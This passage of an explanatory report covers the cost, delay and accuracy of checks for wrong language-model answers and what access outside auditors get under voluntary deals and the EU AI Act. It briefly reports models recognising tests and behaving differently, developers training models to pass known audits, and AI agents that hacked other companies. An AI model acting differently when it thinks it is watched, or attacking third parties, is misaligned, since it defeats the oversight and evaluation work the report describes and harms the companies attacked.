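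| Ten samples, sent after the answer | after the slowest sample | about 31 |
| Ten samples, one after another | after the last sample | about 120 |

The timing of a warning determines what you can do with it. A probe on the question lets you stop the model before it writes anything, which saves most of the cost of the query. You can also send the question to a stronger model without the user noticing much delay. The probe's advantage grows with longer reasoning, since 2,000 reasoning tokens take 40 seconds at this speed and its warning still arrives after one second.

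If the application shows the answer as the model writes it, the user has probably read most of it before a warning that follows the answer appears. The application can add the warning late or hold back the whole answer until the check is done. If it holds the answer back for a confidence score in the same reply, the user sees nothing for 11 seconds instead of one. Most of that wait is the time the model takes to write the answer, so shorter answers help more than a faster check.

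### Waiting for the slowest sample

In principle, ten samples run in parallel should take no longer than one answer, but a check that needs all ten has to wait for the slowest. If 95% of calls finish within 20 seconds and the calls are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten takes longer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The chance is 23% with five samples and 64% with 20.

The median wait for ten samples is the 93rd percentile of a single call's delay, because 0.93¹⁰ is about one half. For 95% of checks to finish by a deadline, 99.5% of single calls must finish by then.

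Real calls are not quite independent. Ten samples of a hard question may all involve long reasoning, and a busy server delays them all. When slow calls cluster, fewer than 40% of checks contain a slow sample, but those that do may contain several. It is best to measure the delay of whole checks as well as single calls.

Two tricks shorten the wait. If at least six of ten samples must match the answer, you can stop as soon as six match or five do not, and the result is the same as with all ten. You could also send 12 samples and use the first ten to arrive, which cuts the chance of waiting beyond the 95th percentile from 40% to 2% for 20% more money. But this discards the samples with the longest reasoning, which may be the ones that reach a different answer, so you should also set the threshold using the first ten of 12.

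### What samples share on your own hardware

Someone who hosts the model pays for computing time instead of tokens, and ten samples can cost less than ten times as much as one answer because they share some of the computation.

Eleven answers to the same question can share the cache that the server builds during prefill. With a 1,000-token prompt, the server then processes 1,000 prompt tokens instead of 11,000.

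Answers written side by side share the model's weights. To write one more token, the processor has to read all the weights from memory, about 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. A processor that reads two terabytes per second needs about 8 milliseconds for that, whether it is extending one answer or eleven. On an otherwise idle server, writing eleven answers together may therefore take only a little longer than writing one.

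They do not share the tokens they write. Each sample needs its own calculations at every step and its own cache entries, which take up memory. The size of the cache for one token is

2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number.

For a model with the layout of Llama 3.1 8B, the key-value cache takes up 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token. Eleven 500-token answers take up 2.2 gigabytes if each has its own copy of a 1,000-token prompt, and 0.85 gigabytes if they share one copy. If each answer also contains 2,000 reasoning tokens, sharing reduces the total only from 5.0 to 3.7 gigabytes.

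Memory limits how many answers a server can write at once. A busy server is already handling as many requests as it can, so ten extra samples take places that other users' requests would have had. Those samples then cost nearly ten times as much as writing one answer, and only the prompt adds almost no cost.

Sampling can be much cheaper for a host than for a customer. As an invented example, suppose a processor costs $2 an hour and generates 2,000 tokens per second across all its requests. That is 7.2 million tokens an hour at about $0.28 per million, so ten 500-token samples cost about $0.0014. At that price a host may be able to sample every answer, and would use a probe instead mainly for shorter delay or better accuracy.

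### Running the costly check only on doubtful answers

Customers who pay $0.28 for a check can avoid most of the cost with a staged check. They run a cheap check on every answer and refer only the doubtful ones to a costly check. If the cheap check costs c₁, the costly one costs c₂ and r is the share of queries referred, the average extra cost per query is

c₁ + r · c₂.

If every query gets a stated-confidence check and 8% are referred for ten samples, the average cost per query is $0.0004 + 0.08 × $0.28 = $0.0228. A million queries then cost $22,800, compared with $280,000 if all of them are sampled ten times. With caching, the first sample for each referred query can store the prompt and the other nine can read it, which lowers the average to about $0.017.

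The first check has to be cheap because it runs on every query. A separate confidence call with 300 reasoning tokens costs $0.0248, which raises the average cost per query to $0.047, more than half of which is for the call itself. Drawing two samples for every answer and eight more for a quarter of them would cost an average of $0.112 per query.

With staged checks and the speeds in the timeline, 92% of users would wait an extra 0.2 seconds for the confidence score. The other 8% would wait until about 31 seconds after their question, because sampling cannot start until the score arrives.

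The better the cheap check ranks answers, the more errors reach the costly one. The table assumes that 5% of answers are wrong and that the scores of right and wrong answers follow separate bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC of the cheap check | Errors referred, if you refer 8% of queries | Queries to refer to include 80% of errors | Average cost of the samples in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 18% | 63% | $0.18 |
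| 0.80 | 37% | 39% | $0.11 |
| 0.90 | 58% | 20% | $0.06 |

Stated confidence mostly had an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.8 in the tests described earlier, so a customer who uses it to choose which 8% of queries to check further should expect to miss most errors.

Referral shares also come in jumps, because models often give many answers the same score.

### Evidence from three staged systems

The most detailed results are from Google, where Kramár and colleagues paired their probe for cyberattack requests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify requests. They set two thresholds for the probe's score. The system accepts requests that score below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper one as attacks, and sends the rest to Flash.

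The probe alone had a weighted test error of 2.64%, and Flash alone had one of 2.04%. Combining them gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The researchers also describe a setting that calls Flash for 8% of requests and has a lower error than either the probe or a language model alone. The two results probably come from different thresholds, because calling Flash for 8% of requests must cost at least 8% as much as calling it every time, while a fiftieth of the cost corresponds to roughly 2% of requests.

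Calling the language model more often than at the best setting made the results worse. The probe was apparently more reliable than the model on requests with extreme scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also a worse second check than the cheaper Flash at every budget, so a more expensive model is not necessarily better.

The error bars for most of the settings overlap, and the researchers chose the best settings using the test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it is. A second model may also be less useful for catching wrong answers than for catching attack requests, because it may not know the right answer either.

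McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, 2025) found a smaller saving. Their probe uses the hidden states of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to detect conversations in which a bad answer could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best language model caught 55%, so neither was good enough to act on alone.

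The researchers ranked the conversations by probe score, sent those closest to the middle of the ranking to a language model, and averaged the two scores. Sending 40% of the conversations to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model worked as well as sending all of them. The combination generally matched the language models at a half to a third of the cost. Results improved even when the second model was small and did worse than the probe, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. The combination did not beat the strongest model, a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama.

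Their referral rule, which refers the middle of the ranking, would be a poor choice for most error checks. Half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so high-stakes and low-stakes conversations overlapped in the middle. If only 5% of answers are wrong, the middle consists almost entirely of correct answers, and the doubtful ones are near the risky end. The band of referred answers should surround the alarm threshold instead.

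In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested a staged check that needs only the models' text output. They drew ten samples from the model being checked and measured how often pairs of samples disagreed. They accepted the answer if disagreement was very low and flagged it if disagreement was very high. Otherwise, they drew ten answers from a second model and flagged the original if the two models' answers disagreed too much.

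Researchers first trained a neural network to extract as much information as possible from the disagreement among one model's samples, and it barely beat the best existing methods. Better formulas for measuring that agreement can therefore improve detection only slightly, while a second model adds new information. The researchers then tested 20 pairs of open models on three sets of factual questions. Checking every question with Llama-3-70B as the second model raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10. A weaker second model could also help, although it worked best when used for only some of the questions.

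| Share of the gain kept | Questions sent to the second model |
|---|---|
| 70% | 40% to 49% |
| 90% | 65% to 83% |
| 95% | 72% to 87% |

Keeping 95% of the gain cuts the second model's cost by only 13.5% to 28%, and the method draws ten samples for every question before using the second model. At the prices above, those samples cost $0.28. If the second model costs the same as the first, sending it 40% of questions adds another $0.11. The method adds a second model's opinion to sampling, but it doesn't replace a cheap first check.

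The three systems referred very different shares of cases, from a few percent at Google to most of the questions in Xue and colleagues' test. Google's probe was trained on labelled examples of the task and was nearly as accurate as the model it referred cases to, so it could decide almost every case without referral. When the second check uses information that the first lacks, you lose accuracy on the cases you don't refer.

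### Confident errors never reach the second check

A staged check can't catch an error that its cheaper first check accepts. In Sánchez's test of financial questions, none of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers had a score below 90, so a system that referred only answers below that score to a second check would have missed all 21 errors, however accurate the second check was.

Staging the checks can miss many wrong answers even when the first check has a decent signal. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. If a cheap check with an AUROC of 0.80 refers 80 answers for sampling, they include about 19 of the 50 wrong ones. If sampling catches 80% of wrong answers and falsely flags 10% of correct ones, the results are as follows.

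| | Staged, 8% referred | Ten samples for every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 15 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| False alarms | 6 | 95 |
| Extra cost | $22.80 | $280 |
| Cost per error caught | $1.52 | $7.00 |

Staging costs less per error caught and produces far fewer false alarms, but the cost of catching each additional error is a better basis for choosing. Sampling every answer costs $257 more and catches 25 more errors, or about $10 for each. Staging is the better choice if an undetected error costs you less than that, but probably not if wrong answers lead to refunds or medical mistakes.

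Even $10 is probably an underestimate, because it assumes that sampling catches confident errors as often as doubtful ones. The model may repeat many of its confident errors in every sample.

A second problem is that a model can repeat the same error across samples. Suppose it gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 40, and the system refers the answer for repeated sampling. If all ten samples agree with it, a system that uses only the second score will accept the answer and discard a correct warning. Averaging the two scores, as McKenzie and colleagues did, keeps some of the first warning. Using a model from another vendor for the second check can also help.

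To learn how many errors the cheap check accepts, people have to look at some of the answers it did not refer. In the example, 31 of the 920 unreferred answers (3.4%) are wrong. Having people label a random sample of 400 will usually give an estimate within two percentage points of the real rate. If the rate is too high, you can refer more answers, or send every question on the topics with the highest error rates straight to the second check, regardless of the model's stated confidence.

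## Choosing signals for an external audit

An external auditor with an answer key can measure how often a model is wrong without an error signal, by asking the questions, marking the answers and counting the errors. If 5% of 1,000 answers are wrong, the true error rate on questions of that kind is probably within 1.4 percentage points of 5%.

Error signals help an auditor when there is no answer key. The auditor may want to find errors in records of real use, check whether a developer's own error monitor works, or learn whether ordinary users could tell that an answer is wrong.

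Suppose an auditor has 10,000 recorded answers, 200 of them wrong, and enough staff to check 500. A random 500 would contain about 10 errors. If the auditor instead checks the 500 answers that a signal ranks as riskiest, the number of errors found depends on the signal's AUROC. The table uses the same bell-curve assumption as the table for staged checks.

| How the auditor picks 500 answers | Errors found, out of 200 |
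|---|---|
| At random | 10 |
| Signal with AUROC 0.65 | 26 |
| Signal with AUROC 0.80 | 61 |
| Signal with AUROC 0.90 | 105 |

The 61 errors are useful examples of what goes wrong, but they are a poor guide to how common errors are, because the auditor looked where errors were likely. Estimating the error rate still requires a random sample.

### Delay, query limits and independence

Delay hardly matters to an auditor, who can draw ten samples per question overnight at batch prices. The number of calls matters more. With 5,000 calls, an auditor could ask 5,000 questions once and measure a 5% error rate to within about 0.6 points. Ten extra samples per question would reduce the number of questions to 454 and widen the margin to about 2 points. It is better to ask many questions once to count errors, and draw extra samples only for a subset.

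The audit also needs to be independent of the developer. If the developer chooses the questions, grades the answers or computes the signal, the audit partly repeats the developer's own claims.

### An audit of a model on people's own devices

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited an on-device language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple offers to app developers. They used only an ordinary laptop and the public programming interface. Apple's published results describe a private version specialised for particular tasks, so the researchers tested the version that developers can put in their apps.

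The auditors had answer keys and used the signals to find out whether a user or a small developer could tell when the model was wrong. They fixed the questions in advance, graded every answer with the same software, and compared the model with three open models of similar size. They counted an answer as confident if the model gave it a score of at least 80 out of 100.

On about 2,900 factual questions, the model's average confidence was 98.8 and the AUROC of its confidence was 0.471. About 68% of its answers were confident and wrong. The software forced replies in this test into a fixed structure, which can suppress reasoning, so the researchers ran a separate test with free-form answers to trivia questions and grade-school maths problems. The average confidence was still about 99, and the AUROC was 0.529 on trivia and 0.519 on maths.

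| Signal | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, maths |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Ratio of hedging to checking phrases in the reasoning | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| That ratio combined with stated confidence | 0.555 | 0.598 |
| Length of the response | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Response length did not help detect errors on trivia but was moderately informative on maths. Pandey and colleagues suggest that length reflects a problem's difficulty only when the model works through it. The hedging ratio added nothing once they accounted for length. Agreement among five samples beat the best low-compute signal by 0.19 on trivia and 0.11 on maths, and both differences were statistically significant.

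The researchers also tested whether users could spot confident errors from the text. They measured 15 visible features, such as length, readability and hedging, in 3,019 confident answers. A classifier trained on these features had an AUROC of 0.548 (confidence interval 0.525 to 0.571). The researchers describe this as equivalent to chance, meaning below 0.60, the minimum they considered useful. The interval excludes 0.5, so the features do contain a little information. They also conclude that this model's errors are harder to spot than those of any of the other three, but the AUROC they report for Gemma, one of those three, is slightly lower, at 0.542.

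### What the five-sample check gave up

Pandey and colleagues then devised a rule under which the system draws five samples and declines to answer if they disagree too much. They chose the threshold on separate questions and tested the rule on 103 factual ones.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per question | 44 | 59 | 0 |
| Five samples, declining on disagreement | 24 | 5 | 74 |

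The system's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 43% to 83%, but it answered only 28% of all questions and gave 20 fewer correct answers. An auditor should report both accuracy and the share of questions answered, because a system that declines almost everything can look very accurate.

The rule also worked on questions with a false premise, such as those asking for facts about something that does not exist. The number of questions that received a confidently invented answer fell from 57 of 76 to two. Declining 72% of these questions at random would have left about 16 such answers, so the samples did disagree more on false premises.

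The test sets for the rule were small. Pandey and colleagues also did not record the version of the model or the operating system, so a later auditor who gets different results cannot tell whether Apple changed the model. Every audit should record the exact version, which takes little effort.

### Whether black-box access is enough

Pandey and colleagues found serious problems without seeing inside the model. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough for audits in general.

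Casper and colleagues argue that text-only (black-box) access cannot support a rigorous audit. No one can test every possible input, so the results depend on which questions the auditor thinks of, and rare failures go unnoticed. A developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault. Although black-box tests can reveal failures, passing a finite number of them does not prove that a model has none. An auditor with only text also cannot separately study parts of the system such as an output filter or an error monitor.

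Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access to the finished model is the minimum that every auditor needs. The model's answers are direct evidence of how it behaves, whereas the same training data, training procedure or design can lead to many different models. Black-box tests also work on any model with the same kind of input and output, so an auditor can reuse them after the developer changes the design. They reveal less about trade secrets and private data, and Cen and Alur warn that overly broad access could undermine a company's competitive advantage or help attackers exploit the system.

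Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits have blind spots, such as the developer's intentions, and suggest adding token probabilities or other information where an audit needs them. They still disagree with Casper and colleagues, mainly about how much access should be the default. Casper and colleagues want deep access whenever an audit is supposed to provide strong assurance, while Cen and Alur would add access only as far as the audit's question requires.

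Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption acts as a legal presumption. Suppose a developer claims that its monitor catches at least 80% of wrong answers, and the auditor has 50 wrong answers to test it on. If regulators presume that the claim is true, the auditor can reject it at the usual 5% level only if the monitor catches 34 or fewer. If the developer has to prove the claim, the monitor must catch at least 45. For any result from 35 to 44, the presumption decides the outcome. With 200 wrong answers, that range would be about half as large as a share of the cases, so a larger test can settle disputes that the presumption would otherwise decide.

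### What each kind of access adds for error detection

The main reason to seek more than black-box access is that probes can catch many of the errors a model repeats in every sample, which repeated sampling cannot detect.

An auditor who receives hidden states can train a probe and compare it with the developer's monitor. If the auditor's probe catches many errors that the monitor misses, the developer had a usable warning and did not act on it. If a well-trained probe also fails, the problem is probably harder to fix. The auditor should also try a classifier that reads only the text, since probes sometimes do little better.

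An auditor who receives only the developer's probe scores has weaker evidence. The scores could come from a different version of the model, or from a monitor that nobody uses in practice. The developer might also have chosen a threshold that makes the results look good. Labelled cases solve part of the problem. The auditor writes questions that the developer has not seen, marks the model's answers, and only then asks for the scores. From the marks and scores, the auditor can calculate the AUROC, detection rate and false-alarm rate without knowing how the probe works.

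| What the auditor receives | What the auditor can check | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Answer text | error rate, stated confidence, sampling agreement | that the tested model is the one in service |
| Answer text and token probabilities | also P(True) and other probability scores | the same |
| Probe scores without labelled cases | how often the monitor would raise an alarm | that the alarms are right |
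| Probe scores for the auditor's own labelled cases | the monitor's AUROC, detection rate and false alarms | that the scores come from the monitor in service |
| Hidden states and labelled cases | whether a new probe does better than the monitor | that the hidden states come from the model in service |

The number of wrong answers limits these tests. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, the auditor has to mark about 1,000 answers to collect 50 errors. Auditors can collect errors faster by using harder questions, but the monitor may catch a different share of those errors than of errors on ordinary questions. They also need to test for false alarms separately, on ordinary questions.

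Charnock and colleagues propose standard levels of disclosure for safety classifiers, and the same levels would suit error monitors. At the minimal level, the developer only lists its safeguards. At the substantial level, it reveals their thresholds and measured performance. At the comprehensive level, it lets evaluators use the classifiers directly. Only the comprehensive level allows an independent test of an error monitor, because reported performance is the developer's own measurement.

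### Inside access without the weights

Developers worry that deep access will leak the model. Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce that risk, drawing partly on other industries.

- **Remote execution.** The auditor sends programs to the developer's servers, which run them on the model and return results. The weights never leave. In one version, the auditor receives a mock model and mock data, writes and debugs the tests on those, and submits the finished code to run on the real model.
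- **On-site work.** The auditor works in a secure room at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. On-site work is more flexible than remote execution, but the auditor has to travel.
- **Legal duties.** Contracts limit what the auditor may disclose, and rules against conflicts of interest stop auditors from profiting from what they learn. Financial auditors already work under such rules.

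Even if the weights stay on the server, outsiders may still reconstruct some parameters from the outputs, as they did with OpenAI's token probabilities. Casper and colleagues propose a process in which a developer can object to a particular request and someone else decides the dispute.

An auditor could upload labelled questions and answers, train an error probe on the developer's machines, and take away only the test results. Even the finished linear probe is small, with only 4,097 numbers for a hidden state of 4,096. The auditor should also run the same code with the labels shuffled. The AUROC on new answers should be close to 0.5, and a much higher value would point to a fault in the procedure, such as test answers that also appear in the training data.

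Charnock and colleagues add temporary accounts that expire automatically, records of which files an evaluator opened, and access limited to what the task requires. Existing arrangements often lack such controls. A 2026 report by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, drew on three workshops with 39 experts. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, developers have no standard procedures for monitoring or revoking access, so evaluators may keep it longer than they need it.

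### What outside evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

In practice, auditors have had little time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A week is enough to train a probe if the auditor already has an answer key and working code, but it leaves little time to investigate a surprising result.

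The UK institute has often received models early. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. In April 2026 the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In July, Parliament heard that the institute was receiving recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

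These arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to the UK institute, although similar American organisations had received it, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received unusually broad access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that customers cannot see, and private information about how they use and monitor AI. The report's description of this access does not mention hidden states. Raw reasoning would still help detect errors, because a text classifier can use it.

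Each company could leave METR's project without public notice until it had approved the use of its private information, and could remove such information from the report. The companies could not veto publication, which METR calls an improvement on earlier agreements. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor central to its assessment, and that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its decisions. An audit of error monitors on the same terms could miss the companies with the worst monitors, because they would have the most reason to leave.

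METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. An auditor could test a developer's error monitor in the same way.

In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research and AVERI ask for more access for outside evaluators, including activations. They want these evaluators to have the same access that a company's own evaluators had, unless the company can show that it is unnecessary. The code of practice already lists activations, gradients and logits among what in-house evaluators may need.

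Apollo Research's main concern is that models can recognise a test and behave differently. In Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model, for example, the model wrote that it might be in a test in 0.8% of cases, while methods that read its internal activations found signs of this in 6.5%. This is evidence that hidden states can reveal something missing from the text, but it concerns deception, not factual mistakes. For error detection, it is a reason to check real use as well as test questions, in case a model is more careful when it recognises a test.

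### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it does not have to rely on voluntary access. Under *Article 92* of the Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act when the information already requested is insufficient, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. The Commission may request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

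That wording leaves open whether hidden states are included. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, is more specific. Access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while interacting with it. It may extend to everything the provider's employees can access. The provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede an appropriate evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

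The regulation does not name activations, but it almost certainly covers them. Hidden states are part of what a running model computes, so inspecting the system state would naturally include them. Anyone with the weights and the hosting infrastructure could also compute them directly. The main limit is that access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. A provider could argue that counting wrong answers needs only an API. The Commission would have a much better reason to ask for hidden states if it were testing whether the provider's internal monitor works.

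Ordinary factual errors alone are also not grounds for an evaluation. The Commission would have to connect them to one of the provider's legal obligations or to a systemic risk. It is therefore more likely to examine an error monitor that a company presents as a safeguard against serious harm than the accuracy of a chatbot's trivia answers.

Private auditors do not gain these rights. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and must consider their ties to providers over at least the previous 12 months. An auditor hired by a customer or the developer still has to negotiate access by contract. The code of practice asks its signatories to give "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues interpret these as black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively. They class some access to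 activations as grey-box, so on their reading a developer could follow best practice without revealing any hidden states.

The Commission's capacity is also limited. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In early December, the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked other companies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission can request access to a model without first opening formal proceedings.
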